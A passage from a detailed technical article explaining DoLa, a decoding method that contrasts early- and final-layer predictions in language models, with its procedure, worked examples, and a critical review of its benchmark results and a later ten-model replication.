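For the name and the year, the divergence was still very high in the upper layers. For function words such as "was" and "the", and for phrases copied from the question such as "Nobel Prize", it became very small from the middle layers onward. The researchers conclude that the model's predictions for easy tokens are settled by the middle layers, but that it keeps changing its predictions for names and dates in the upper layers, possibly adding facts.

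A larger test used 3,250 examples from CoNLL-2003, a dataset in which annotators have marked the names of people, places and organisations. The researchers recorded which layer's prediction diverged most from the final one, separately for tokens inside names ("entity tokens") and for all others. These are the results, with some layers grouped together:

| Layer with the largest JSD | Entity tokens | Other tokens |
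|---|---|---|
| 0 (embedding) | 35.56% | 75.55% |
| 2–14 | 5.1% | 2.2% |
| 16–20 | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| 22–28 | 32.2% | 8.7% |
| 30 | 25.40% | 12.98% |

The most divergent layer was in the upper half of the model for 59% of entity tokens and only 22% of the others. This confirms the difference seen in the Nobel Prize example. Chuang and colleagues point out that the labels contain some noise. They fed the model sentences from the dataset and classified each position by the word that came next in the text, but LLaMA may have been predicting an ordinary word where the text had a name, or the reverse.

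It is less clear why the two kinds of token differ. For a quarter of entity tokens, the prediction that diverged most from the final one came from layer 30, only two layers below the top. If predictions moved steadily towards the final one, layer 0 would always diverge most. The model suddenly recalling facts in late layers could explain this, but so could inaccurate decoding of layer 30, since Belrose and colleagues found that the format of hidden states changes sharply at the final layer in many models.

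Uncertainty might also explain part of the pattern. Names are hard to predict, so the final layer often spreads its probability over many tokens. If the layer-0 prediction is close to flat, it overlaps more with a spread-out final prediction than with a confident one. The greater overlap lowers their JSD, so another layer is more likely to have the highest JSD. The same would then happen with any token that is hard to predict, whether or not it involves a fact. Comparing names with equally unpredictable ordinary words would help separate the two explanations.

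The third premise has another gap because JSD measures only the size of a change, not whether the change is an improvement. The most divergent layer's prediction may also be entirely implausible. For three quarters of ordinary tokens, that layer was the embedding, which contains no information about earlier words.

### The procedure for one token

DoLa picks its early layer from a range of layers called the *candidate bucket*, which the user chooses beforehand. Chuang and colleagues divide LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B in half, the 60-layer LLaMA-33B into three buckets of 20 layers, and the 80-layer LLaMA-65B into four. They test each bucket on validation data and keep the best one for the task. To save time, they consider only the even-numbered layers in the bucket.

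The method then repeats these steps for every token it generates:

1. Run the whole model as usual and compute the final layer's distribution, P.
2. For each candidate layer j, multiply its hidden state at the last position by the unembedding and apply the softmax. This gives the layer prediction Qⱼ.
3. Choose the early layer M, the candidate with the largest divergence:

   M = the j in the bucket that maximises JSD(P, Qⱼ)

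4. Apply the plausibility constraint. Keep token x only if P(x) ≥ 0.1 × the highest probability in P.
5. Give each remaining token the contrast score

   F(x) = log (P(x) / Q_M(x))

   and give every other token a score of minus infinity.
6. Lower the scores of tokens that have already appeared, using a repetition penalty of 1.2.
7. Convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax, then pick a token by greedy decoding or sampling.

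The softmax undoes the logarithm. Without the repetition penalty, the new probability of each remaining token is therefore just its ratio divided by the sum of all the ratios:

new probability of x = (P(x) / Q_M(x)) / Σ (P(y) / Q_M(y))

Chuang and colleagues let the early layer vary from token to token because the CoNLL-2003 results suggest that no single layer suits both names and function words. They added the repetition penalty because DoLa sometimes repeated earlier sentences more than ordinary decoding did, especially in long chains of reasoning. In the standard implementation, the penalty divides a repeated token's score by 1.2 if it is positive and multiplies it by 1.2 if it is negative. A contrast score of 2.08 drops to 1.73, while one near zero hardly changes. The penalty also applies to tokens in the prompt, so it can lower the score of an answer that appears in the question.

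DoLa needs to exclude layer 0 in models with *tied embeddings*, such as GPT-2, which use the same matrix to embed and decode tokens. In these models, decoding the embedding mostly returns the input token. After "The capital of Washington State is", layer 0 would predict another "is". The final layer's prediction is almost always different, so the JSD would be close to its maximum and DoLa would pick layer 0 nearly every time. The subtraction would then mainly penalise "is" and tokens with similar embeddings, regardless of factual accuracy. Chuang and colleagues therefore exclude layer 0 for MPT-7B, which has tied embeddings, but keep it for LLaMA, which has separate matrices.

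The widely used implementation in Hugging Face's Transformers library differs from the description above in a few details that can affect results. It applies the unembedding to early states without the final normalisation, so its early predictions are not quite logit-lens readings. An early state with small entries then produces small logits and a nearly flat distribution. *PruneCD* (2025) reports early predictions that are almost uniform, in which case DoLa's subtraction would have little effect.

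The code also computes a variant of JSD that reverses the order inside both KL terms, averaging KL(M̄‖P) and KL(M̄‖Q), where M̄ is the average of P and Q. Unlike JSD, this variant has no upper limit, and it can rank layers differently, particularly when one prediction gives almost no probability to a token that is likely under the other. The code then divides by the vocabulary size, which doesn't affect the choice of layer. Chuang and colleagues probably also divided by vocabulary size, since they multiplied the values in their Nobel Prize figure by 100,000 to make them readable.

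When the code runs several prompts in a batch, it averages the divergences over all of them and uses one early layer for the whole batch. The output for a prompt can therefore depend on which other prompts are in the batch.

### A worked example and a failure

Suppose a model has to complete "The capital of Washington State is", and DoLa has already chosen its early layer. The probabilities are invented:

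| Token | Early layer | Final layer | Final ÷ early | DoLa output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.08 |
| Olympia | 0.05 | 0.40 | 8 | 0.73 |
| Spokane | 0.05 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.18 |
| the | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.01 |

The top token has a final probability of 0.45, so the plausibility threshold is 0.045 and all four tokens pass. The ratios add up to 11.025, so "Olympia", with a ratio of 8, gets a probability of about 0.73. Greedy decoding would have answered "Seattle", and DoLa corrects the mistake.

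"Spokane" also overtakes "Seattle", although its final-layer probability is less than a quarter as high. Once a token has passed the constraint, its DoLa score depends only on how much its probability has changed, not on how high it is. This makes no difference to greedy decoding here, but sampling would now produce "Spokane" 18% of the time instead of 10%. Extending the movement between layers, as Gera and colleagues describe, would add the change to the final prediction and give each token a weight of P² / Q. "Olympia" would still come first, at 0.84, but "Seattle" would stay ahead of "Spokane", at 0.11 against 0.05.

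The formula also gives an exact condition for when DoLa changes the ranking. A token b overtakes the leader a if both pass the constraint and

Q(a) / Q(b) > P(a) / P(b)

In words, the ratio of a's probability to b's must be higher in the early layer than in the final layer. Here the ratio of "Seattle" to "Olympia" was 10 in the early layer and 1.125 in the final layer.

The same condition can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose the early layer already recognises the correct answer:

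| Token | Early layer | Final layer | Final ÷ early | DoLa output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympia | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Seattle | 0.20 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.60 |
| the | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.15 |

Ordinary greedy decoding outputs "Olympia". DoLa outputs "Seattle", because the probability of "Seattle" doubled between the earlier layer and the final one, while that of "Olympia" fell slightly. The final layer still ranked "Olympia", the correct answer, first, so the error comes entirely from the subtraction. Li and colleagues' summarisation result had a similar cause, since the amateur model already assigned high probability to good outputs.

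Such errors do occur. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports a test of a closely related layer contrast on Mistral-7B, in which subtracting layer 20 corrected 22 of 200 confident errors but made 16 of 200 confident correct answers incorrect.

The plausibility constraint excludes any token with less than a tenth of the top token's final probability, so DoLa cannot promote a correct token below that threshold. If the top token's probability is above about 0.91, no other token can pass, because the rest together have less than 0.09. This protects confident correct answers but also prevents DoLa from changing confident false ones. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that DoLa cannot correct misinformation the model picked up in training.

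### Running cost and availability

DoLa needs little extra computation because an ordinary forward pass already produces all the hidden states. Most of the extra work is multiplying the hidden state at each candidate layer (typically eight to ten layers) by the unembedding matrix. Contrastive decoding, by comparison, has to run a second model for every token.

Chuang and colleagues timed greedy decoding on 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often answer wrongly, generating 50 tokens for each:

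| Model | Ordinary decoding (ms per token) | DoLa (ms per token) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 45.4 | 48.0 | 1.06 |
| LLaMA-13B | 77.3 | 83.1 | 1.08 |
| LLaMA-33B | 146.7 | 156.7 | 1.07 |
| LLaMA-65B | 321.6 | 324.9 | 1.01 |

Peak memory for LLaMA-7B rose by about 150 megabytes, or roughly 1%. These figures are for one prompt at a time and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The overhead is probably higher for many newer models because their vocabularies are larger. Llama 3's is about four times as large, so decoding each candidate layer takes about four times as many operations at the same width. Testing buckets on validation data takes additional time, but only once per task.

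The original code from Chuang and colleagues supports only the first generation of LLaMA models and includes a modified copy of an old version of Transformers. Hugging Face later added DoLa to the Transformers library, where users could turn it on with a single setting. The release notes for version 4.56.0, *pypi transformers 4.56.0*, list it among the decoding strategies since removed. The code is now in a separate repository on Hugging Face's site, and users must load it from there and give Transformers permission to run it. This version works only with models that generate text from left to right with a single stack of layers, and it does not support beam search, which keeps several candidate texts at once.

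The settings in Hugging Face's former built-in version of DoLa follow the original experiments. According to its guide, *Generation strategies*, users can choose "low" or "high" candidate layers or list their own. For models with up to 40 layers, "low" and "high" mean the lower and upper halves. For deeper models, they mean the first and last 20 layers. The guide recommends "high" for short factual answers and "low" for longer reasoning, and advises against using DoLa on small models such as GPT-2.

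The guide's example uses DoLa with "high" candidate layers on SmolLM-1.7B, another fairly small model, to answer a question about the world's highest peak. The output correctly names Mount Everest, but it repeats the name immediately, gives the height as almost 9.5 kilometres (it is about 8.85), and gives "Himalaya" as the Nepali name. The guide does not show the model's output without DoLa.

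## What DoLa's own experiments found

Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa mainly on Meta's first LLaMA models, released in early 2023 with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. DoLa raised most scores, but the gains varied widely between tests. The researchers also tried subtracting other layers, and several of those results fit poorly with the idea that DoLa works by bringing out facts the later layers add.

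### TruthfulQA and FACTOR

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that could lead a model to repeat a popular misconception. When asked "What happens if you smash a mirror?", a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters answered that the mirror would shatter into a million pieces. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion, answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. Larger models were generally less truthful, which makes sense if models learn false answers from text that people write.

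In the multiple-choice version, each question comes with several true and false reference answers. The model never sees them as a list. The tester computes the likelihood of each answer separately, as a continuation of the question. Suppose a model's likelihoods, scaled to add up to one, look like this (the answers and numbers are invented):

| Answer | Status | Share of likelihood |
|---|---|---|
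| The mirror breaks | True, marked as best | 0.35 |
| You might cut yourself | True | 0.10 |
| You get seven years of bad luck | False | 0.30 |
| Someone in the house falls ill | False | 0.25 |

*MC1* is 1 if the answer marked as best scores higher than every false one, as it does here. *MC2* is the true answers' share of the total, here 0.45. *MC3* is the fraction of true answers that score higher than every false one, here one out of two. Testers average each score over all the questions and report it as a percentage.

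In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) warn that many reference answers paraphrase one another, so a model that sees all the options at once can do well by picking the odd one out. This doesn't affect DoLa's results, because the model scored each answer without seeing the others.

FACTOR, from Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models*, tests more specific facts. Each item gives the beginning of an article and four possible next sentences. One is the original, and the other three are false variants that another language model wrote by changing as little as possible. In one example, the article has just reported that a man called Donne became the Queen's Representative to the Cook Islands in 1982. The original sentence has him becoming Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu in 1985, after that term.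 The variants change the year to 1987, for instance, or have him decline the post. A model gets the item right if the original has the highest score:

score(sentence) = log P(sentence | article so far) / number of tokens in the sentence

Random guessing would get 25% right. The Wikipedia set has 2,994 items and the news set has 1,036. Muhlgay and colleagues checked a sample of the variants by hand and found that about 98% were false.

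FACTOR is closer than TruthfulQA to DoLa's motivating example, in which a model has to give "Olympia" a higher probability than "Seattle". TruthfulQA is narrower and measures whether a model avoids errors that people often repeat.

### Multiple-choice results

Chuang and colleagues compared DoLa with ordinary decoding and two other methods. One was contrastive decoding, with LLaMA-7B as the amateur for the three larger models. The other was inference-time intervention (ITI), a 2023 method that uses labelled TruthfulQA answers to find attention heads associated with truthfulness, then shifts their outputs as the model runs. All scores are percentages:

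| Model | Method | FACTOR news | FACTOR Wikipedia | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Ordinary | 58.3 | 58.6 | 25.6 | 40.6 | 19.2 |
| | ITI | – | – | 25.9 | – | – |
| | DoLa | 62.0 | 62.2 | 32.2 | 63.8 | 32.1 |
| 13B | Ordinary | 61.1 | 62.6 | 28.3 | 43.3 | 20.8 |
| | Contrastive | 62.3 | 64.4 | 24.4 | 41.0 | 19.0 |
| | DoLa | 62.5 | 66.2 | 28.9 | 64.9 | 34.8 |
| 33B | Ordinary | 63.8 | 69.5 | 31.7 | 49.5 | 24.2 |
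| | Contrastive | 63.3 | 71.3 | 33.0 | 51.8 | 25.7 |
| | DoLa | 65.4 | 70.3 | 30.5 | 62.3 | 34.0 |
| 65B | Ordinary | 63.6 | 72.2 | 30.8 | 46.9 | 22.7 |
| | Contrastive | 64.6 | 71.3 | 29.3 | 47.0 | 21.5 |
| | DoLa | 66.2 | 72.4 | 31.1 | 64.6 | 34.3 |

On TruthfulQA, DoLa raised MC2 by 13 to 23 points and MC3 by 10 to 14 points, although half of the MC2 gain at 7B came from leaving out DoLa's final softmax. MC1 rose by 6.6 points at 7B, but hardly changed at 13B and 65B and fell at 33B. The increase at 65B was equivalent to two or three of the 817 questions.

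Chuang and colleagues attribute the 1.2-point drop at 33B to MC1 being a winner-takes-all score that fluctuates more than the others, which is reasonable for a drop that small. But MC1 barely improved in any of the three larger models, while MC3 improved in all of them. This suggests that DoLa mostly helped true answers other than the one marked as best.

DoLa raised all eight FACTOR scores, by 2.2 points on average. Chuang and colleagues describe the gains as 2 to 4 points, but four of the eight were smaller. The smallest gain, for the 65B model on Wikipedia, amounts to about six test items. Using DoLa with the 7B model helped about as much as switching to the 13B model. Contrastive decoding did better than DoLa only for the 33B model on Wikipedia.

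### Written answers

In the main version of TruthfulQA, the model writes its own answers. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that always replied "I have no comment" would be 100% truthful. Testers therefore also judge whether each answer is informative, and the main score is the percentage of answers that are both truthful and informative. Chuang and colleagues used two fine-tuned GPT-3 models as judges. Lin and colleagues found that this kind of judge agreed with human ratings of truthfulness 90–96% of the time.

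| Model | Method | True | Informative | Both | "I have no comment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Ordinary | 30.4 | 96.3 | 26.9 | 2.9 |
| | ITI | 49.1 | – | 43.5 | – |
| | DoLa | 42.1 | 98.3 | 40.8 | 0.6 |
| 13B | Ordinary | 38.8 | 93.6 | 32.4 | 6.7 |
| | Contrastive | 55.3 | 80.2 | 44.4 | 20.3 |
| | DoLa | 48.8 | 94.9 | 44.6 | 2.1 |
| 33B | Ordinary | 62.5 | 69.0 | 31.7 | 38.1 |
| | Contrastive | 81.5 | 45.0 | 36.7 | 62.7 |
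| | DoLa | 56.4 | 92.4 | 49.1 | 8.2 |
| 65B | Ordinary | 50.2 | 84.5 | 34.8 | 19.1 |
| | Contrastive | 75.0 | 57.9 | 43.4 | 44.6 |
| | DoLa | 54.3 | 94.7 | 49.2 | 4.8 |

DoLa raised the combined score by 12 to 17 points, the paper's main result. For example, LLaMA-33B ordinarily said that you should wait 24 hours before reporting a missing person, but with DoLa it correctly said that you can go to the police immediately. At 7B, DoLa came close to ITI without training on labelled answers.

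Part of the gain came from answering more often. At 33B, the model refused to answer 38% of the questions with ordinary decoding and 8% with DoLa. Among informative answers, the share that was true rose from 46% to 53%. If that share had stayed at 46%, the extra answers alone would have added about 11 of the 17 points. The extra answers also brought more errors, raising the share of all answers that contained a falsehood from 37.5% to 43.6%. For example, when asked about the effects of red shoes, the model had no comment with ordinary decoding, but with DoLa it claimed that red shoes make it harder to hide. DoLa therefore made the 33B model more willing to answer but less truthful overall, although Chuang and colleagues write that it consistently improves truthfulness. Truthfulness did improve at the other three sizes, by 4 to 12 points.

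Contrastive decoding had the opposite effect, and up to 63% of its answers were refusals. Chuang and colleagues suggest that the large model follows instructions better than its 7B amateur, so subtracting the amateur's predictions makes the reply "I have no comment", which the prompt mentions, more likely. Contrastive decoding's informative answers were true more often than DoLa's (75% against 52% at 65B), perhaps because the questions that still got informative answers were easier. Which method is better therefore depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer.

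These results are for base models from 2023. The human participant in the original TruthfulQA study gave answers that were both true and informative 87% of the time, far above any score in the table. By early 2025, Evans and colleagues judged that the strongest chat model they tested was probably close to human level on a new two-option version of the test. They credited much of the improvement in truthfulness to training after the initial next-word stage.

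### Reasoning and chat

In two further tests, the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. StrategyQA asks yes-or-no questions that take several steps, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. GSM8K consists of maths word problems. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

| Model | StrategyQA: ordinary | Contrastive | DoLa | GSM8K: ordinary | Contrastive | DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
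| 7B | 60.1 | – | 64.1 | 10.8 | – | 10.5 |
| 13B | 66.6 | 60.3 | 67.6 | 16.7 | 9.1 | 18.0 |
| 33B | 69.9 | 66.7 | 72.1 | 33.8 | 28.4 | 35.5 |
| 65B | 70.5 | 70.5 | 72.9 | 51.2 | 44.0 | 54.0 |

DoLa helped a little in seven of the eight cases. The exception is GSM8K at 7B, where the model solves so few problems that there may be little for DoLa to bring out.

Contrastive decoding mostly made results worse. Chuang and colleagues explain that a 7B amateur model can already reason to some extent, so subtracting its prediction removes good reasoning, whereas LLaMA's lower layers lack this ability. To test whether the amateur was too strong, they repeated GSM8K with amateurs of 1.3 to 7 billion parameters from related model families. With the smallest one, the 33B model scored 34.9, just above ordinary decoding and 0.6 points below DoLa, but the 65B model scored only 46.4. Contrasting with an early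 layer therefore worked better in these tests, though only slightly better than using the smallest amateur at 33B.

To test DoLa in chat, the researchers had GPT-4 compare its answers with those from ordinary decoding on the 80 questions of the Vicuna QA benchmark. GPT-4 judged DoLa's answers better overall, most clearly at 13B and 33B. This is weak evidence that the answers were more factual, because GPT-4's judgments also depended on other qualities. In a separate test, the researchers told GPT-4 to ignore factual accuracy and rate only grammar and cohesion from 1 to 10. DoLa's ratings were again much higher at 13B (7.98 against 7.06) and 33B (7.84 against 6.89), and about the same as ordinary decoding at 65B. Better writing could therefore account for some of DoLa's advantage in the first test.

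GPT-4 also made factual mistakes when grading. One question asked how many atoms are in a grain of salt. DoLa's answer used a grain mass of 0.018 grams, included two sodium atoms in each unit of sodium chloride (there is one), and arrived at 7 × 10²⁵ atoms. A grain of that mass contains about 4 × 10²⁰ atoms, so the answer was nearly 200,000 times too high. GPT-4 gave it 8 out of 10 and called it more accurate than the answer from ordinary decoding, which was also wrong and got 4.

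### Subtracting other layers

If DoLa works by subtracting a plausible but less factual prediction, it should matter a good deal which layer it subtracts. These are the MC2 scores on TruthfulQA for several choices:

| What DoLa subtracts | 7B | 13B | 33B | 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary decoding) | 40.6 | 43.3 | 49.5 | 46.9 |
| Layer 0, the embedding | 61.7 | 62.3 | 61.1 | 63.6 |
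| Layer with the largest JSD, from all even-numbered layers | 63.9 | 62.3 | 61.5 | 62.0 |
| Layer with the largest JSD, from the top bucket (standard DoLa) | 63.8 | 64.9 | 62.3 | 64.6 |
| One fixed layer, chosen on validation data | 68.3 | 66.9 | 61.9 | 63.7 |

Subtracting layer 0 alone gives about nine tenths of DoLa's MC2 gain at every model size. The embedding reflects only the current token, so it cannot encode a plausible wrong answer to the question. This seriously weakens the claim that DoLa works by subtracting a plausible but less factual answer, at least as an explanation of the MC2 scores. Chuang and colleagues note only that this variant improves on ordinary decoding and falls short of full DoLa. On MC3, full DoLa leads the layer 0 variant by a clearer margin of 2 to 5 points, so the upper layers contribute something.

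In the third row, the JSD rule chose from more layers, and MC2 was lower at the three larger sizes and MC3 was lower at all four. Having more layers to choose from should not have lowered the scores if the largest divergence identified the best layer. The result fits the earlier finding that for ordinary words the rule usually picks layer 0 when it can.

At 7B, the best fixed layer was layer 30, only two below the top. It beat DoLa on all three scores, with an MC3 of 40.0 against 32.1. At 13B, layer 38 of 40 also beat DoLa on all three. These layers' predictions come after nearly all of the model's computation and layer 0's come before any of it, but subtracting either raises MC2 by more than 18 points. The gain therefore depends little on how much factual information the subtracted layer contains. Research on factual recall mostly attributes it to the middle layers, which makes it less likely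 that the gain comes from important facts added by the last two.

At 33B and 65B, fixed layers did no better than DoLa overall, and the best layer was quite different for the two halves of the validation data (36 and 72 at 65B, for example). On FACTOR, a fixed low layer beat DoLa in seven of eight comparisons, usually by about a point. On the reasoning tasks, DoLa beat the fixed low layer in seven of eight. Choosing a layer for each token therefore seems to help when the model writes long answers, but not when it scores short answers or single sentences.

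Chuang and colleagues prefer the flexible choice of layer to a fixed one because it is more robust and needs only two to four validation runs instead of 16 to 40. They report, for example, that layer 10 was best for LLaMA-7B on one sample of GSM8K problems and layer 2 on another. Each sample contained about 750 problems, of which the model solves roughly 80, so chance could easily have changed which layer did best. The example shows that a fixed layer is hard to choose reliably, but not that different problems need different layers.

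Choosing the layer at random gives more support to the JSD rule. The FACTOR scores were:

| Model | News: ordinary | Random layer | DoLa | Wikipedia: ordinary | Random layer | DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 58.3 | 60.0 | 62.0 | 58.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 |
| 13B | 61.1 | 53.8 | 62.5 | 62.6 | 54.8 | 66.2 |
| 33B | 63.8 | 61.4 | 65.4 | 69.5 | 66.1 | 70.3 |
| 65B | 63.6 | 62.1 | 66.2 | 72.2 | 67.2 | 72.4 |

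Chuang and colleagues conclude that selecting a layer at random is worse than ordinary decoding and that the JSD rule is therefore essential. Random selection was worse for the three larger models, but it beat ordinary decoding on both sets for the 7B model. "Essential" is also too strong because a fixed low layer works well on FACTOR. Random selection might do harm because some layers are unsuitable, or because switching layers from one token to the next adds noise to a sentence's total score. Either would explain why both the JSD rule and a fixed layer do better.

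### Different buckets for different tasks

Based on validation, the researchers always chose the highest bucket of layers for TruthfulQA, such as layers 16 to 31 at 7B and 60 to 79 at 65B. They always chose the lowest for FACTOR and GSM8K, which was layers 0 to 15 at 7B and 0 to 19 in the larger models. They also used the GSM8K bucket for StrategyQA and chat.

Chuang and colleagues attribute this to answer length. They expect a high layer to provide the best contrast for TruthfulQA answers, which are short and depend on a few key words. FACTOR sentences contain many easy words whose predictions hardly change in the upper half of the model, and contrasting those words with a high layer may do more harm than good.

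This explanation is plausible, but it fits poorly with the purpose of the JSD rule, which is to choose different early layers for easy and difficult tokens automatically. If the rule did this well, one wide bucket would suit every task. The low buckets also raise the same problem as the layer-0 test. Layers 0 to 15 of LLaMA-7B probably contain few complete but wrong answers to a maths problem, so on GSM8K the subtraction must do something other than remove a less factual competing answer.

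Choosing the bucket also uses labelled examples from TruthfulQA, whose two halves served in turn as validation data. Lin and colleagues intended the benchmark for methods with no settings tuned on its questions. This tuning probably inflates the scores very little, since there are only two to four buckets to choose from. The results with all layers as candidates suggest the same.

### The repetition penalty

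On StrategyQA and GSM8K, Chuang and colleagues found that the repetition penalty improved DoLa's results and worsened ordinary decoding's. Contrastive decoding improved slightly but still scored below ordinary decoding. The penalty probably hurts ordinary decoding because a worked solution has to reuse names and numbers from the question. DoLa's solutions have to reuse them too, so the penalty must help DoLa more by curbing its tendency to repeat itself than it hurts by discouraging this reuse.

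Subtraction strengthens anything that the later layers add, which can include copies of earlier text as well as facts. In nostalgebraist's GPT-2 example, the second "plasma" became the top prediction only in the last few layers, and a contrast with a low layer would strongly favour such a word. DoLa's reasoning scores therefore reflect the subtraction and the repetition penalty together.

### MPT-7B and GPT-2 Medium

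To see whether DoLa works outside the LLaMA family, the researchers applied it to MosaicML's MPT-7B. The share of written TruthfulQA answers that were true and informative rose from 26.6% to 46.0%. Scores rose by 1.1 points on FACTOR's news set, 3.3 on its Wikipedia set and 0.8 on StrategyQA. The GSM8K score fell from 8.3 to 8.0. In the first version of their paper, Chuang and colleagues attributed this drop to the model's limited ability in maths. These results are good evidence that DoLa's gains do not depend on something specific to LLaMA. The gains also do not depend on subtracting the embedding, which the researchers excluded for this model.

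GPT-2 Medium, with about 335 million parameters, did worse with DoLa on every test. MC1 and MC2 fell by about half a point and MC3 by 3.6. On FACTOR, accuracy dropped from 41.0% to 22.2% on news and from 31.6% to 20.9% on Wikipedia, both below the 25% expected from guessing. Chuang and colleagues suggest that small models learn too few facts for their layers to differ much in factual knowledge.

That would explain a lack of improvement, but not such a large decline. If the layers had differed only slightly in factual knowledge, the subtraction should have made the choice between options close to random, with accuracy near 25%. The actual accuracy on nearly 3,000 Wikipedia items was 20.9%, which is too low to be chance, so the subtraction favoured false sentences. This is possibly because DoLa decodes GPT-2's middle layers with the model's own unembedding, which may give poor predictions at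 those layers. Gera and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own output matrices, yet they still had the impression that their contrast increased hallucination. This gives some support to the model-size explanation. Running the FACTOR test with their trained matrices would help separate the two explanations.

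## The test of DoLa on ten models

Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa almost entirely on the first LLaMA models. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) ran it on ten models from seven families in *Steering off Course*, a wider check on methods that change a model's behaviour without retraining it. Only two of the ten models clearly improved on TruthfulQA. Da Silva and colleagues also traced much of the original multiple-choice gain to how Chuang and colleagues had added up the scores.

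### Models and settings

The models have between 6.9 and 72 billion parameters. Da Silva and colleagues tested them on FACTOR's news set and the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. They left out the version of TruthfulQA with written answers because OpenAI no longer offers the GPT-3 models used to judge those answers.

Da Silva and colleagues tuned two settings for each model, the candidate bucket and the plausibility threshold. For the smaller models, they chose the bucket from the lower half of the layers, the middle half, the upper half and all layers. For the three largest, they chose from the four quarters. Chuang and colleagues give the threshold as 0.1. Da Silva and colleagues tried 0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, where 0 switches the constraint off.

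The search first compared the four buckets at a threshold of 0.1 and kept the one with the best MC1 score (or the best accuracy on FACTOR). It then tried the six thresholds with that bucket alone, so it covered nine of the 24 possible combinations. The reported scores come from the same questions used to choose the settings, which favours DoLa because the best of nine scores is usually a little too high by luck.

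### Scores before and after DoLa

Each cell gives the score with ordinary decoding and then with DoLa, in per cent. The thresholds are those selected for TruthfulQA:

| Model | Threshold | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 | FACTOR news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0 | 26 → 32 | 41 → 52 | 19 → 28 | 58 → 63 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0 | 23 → 26 | 37 → 52 | 18 → 23 | 51 → 48 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0 | 29 → 29 | 43 → 44 | 21 → 21 | 72 → 73 |
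| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 32 → 32 | 49 → 49 | 24 → 24 | 76 → 76 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 32 → 32 | 48 → 48 | 24 → 24 | 76 → 76 |
| OLMo 7B | 0 | 25 → 25 | 40 → 40 | 19 → 19 | 67 → 67 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0 | 35 → 35 | 56 → 56 | 28 → 28 | 85 → 86 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.1 | 37 → 34 | 54 → 54 | 27 → 27 | 83 → 82 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.1 | 39 → 37 | 58 → 51 | 30 → 30 | 69 → 68 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.5 | 44 → 39 | 63 → 46 | 33 → 30 | 82 → 82 |

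LLaMA-7B improved on every measure, so the original result for that model held up when a second team tested it. Pythia improved on TruthfulQA but got worse on FACTOR. Five models' scores hardly changed, and the other three models got worse on at least one TruthfulQA score. Da Silva and colleagues state on their conference poster that DoLa does not improve performance on TruthfulQA, but that claim is too strong, since their own table shows gains for LLaMA-7B and Pythia.

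The biggest drop in the table, Qwen 2 72B's fall from 63 to 46 on MC2, is mostly due to the threshold the search chose. The search chose 0.5 because it got nine more questions right on MC1 than 0.1 did. With the same bucket and a threshold of 0.1, MC2 was 60. DoLa did worse than ordinary decoding on all three scores at every setting tried for this model, but the drop on MC2 was usually much smaller than 17 points.

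Some of the baselines are also uncertain, because the appendix and the main table give different scores for ordinary decoding on three models. The appendix baseline for Qwen 2 7B matches DoLa's scores with the lowest bucket to four decimal places on all three measures, so it is probably a copying error. For Llama 3 70B, the appendix baseline is 1.5 to 2.4 points above DoLa. If that baseline is correct, DoLa causes a small loss on this model rather than no change.

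### The threshold behind the unchanged scores

The threshold does not explain the null results, because all five models that showed no change had a selected threshold of 0, which excludes no tokens. A high threshold could cause a null result when a model writes text. If a token needs 90% of the top token's probability to be kept, the top token is usually the only one left, and DoLa gives the same output as ordinary greedy decoding.

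A high threshold has a different effect when a tester scores fixed answers. Chuang and colleagues give each excluded token a score of −1,000, because a score of minus infinity would make the whole answer's total minus infinity. An ordinary token lowers the total by only a few units, so one excluded token outweighs all the ordinary ones. People wrote the reference answers, and many of these probably contain at least one excluded token, meaning one to which the model gives less than a tenth of its top token's probability. With the constraint on, the ranking therefore depends mainly on how many excluded tokens each answer contains, and the subtraction matters only when two answers contain the same number.

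LLaMA-7B shows how much this matters. With the softmax applied and the upper half of the layers as candidates, its scores were:

| Setting | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 25.7 | 40.6 | 19.2 |
| DoLa, threshold 0.1 | 25.5 | 44.1 | 19.3 |
| DoLa, threshold 0 | 31.8 | 52.0 | 28.0 |
| DoLa, as Chuang and colleagues report it | 31.9 | 52.2 | 28.2 |

The last two rows are almost identical, which suggests that Chuang and colleagues' multiple-choice scores also come from runs without the constraint, although they give the threshold as 0.1. At 0.1, most of the gain disappears. Few people would use the version of DoLa that does well on this test to write text, because without the constraint a nonsensical token can get the highest score from the ratio of two tiny probabilities.

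Pythia's TruthfulQA gain also came with the constraint off. On FACTOR, Pythia scored 51% with ordinary decoding. DoLa with the lower half of the layers as candidates scored 46% at a threshold of 0.1 and 28% with the constraint off, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The TruthfulQA gain is hard to attribute to better recall of facts if a similar setting leaves the model little better than chance at recognising a true sentence in a news article.

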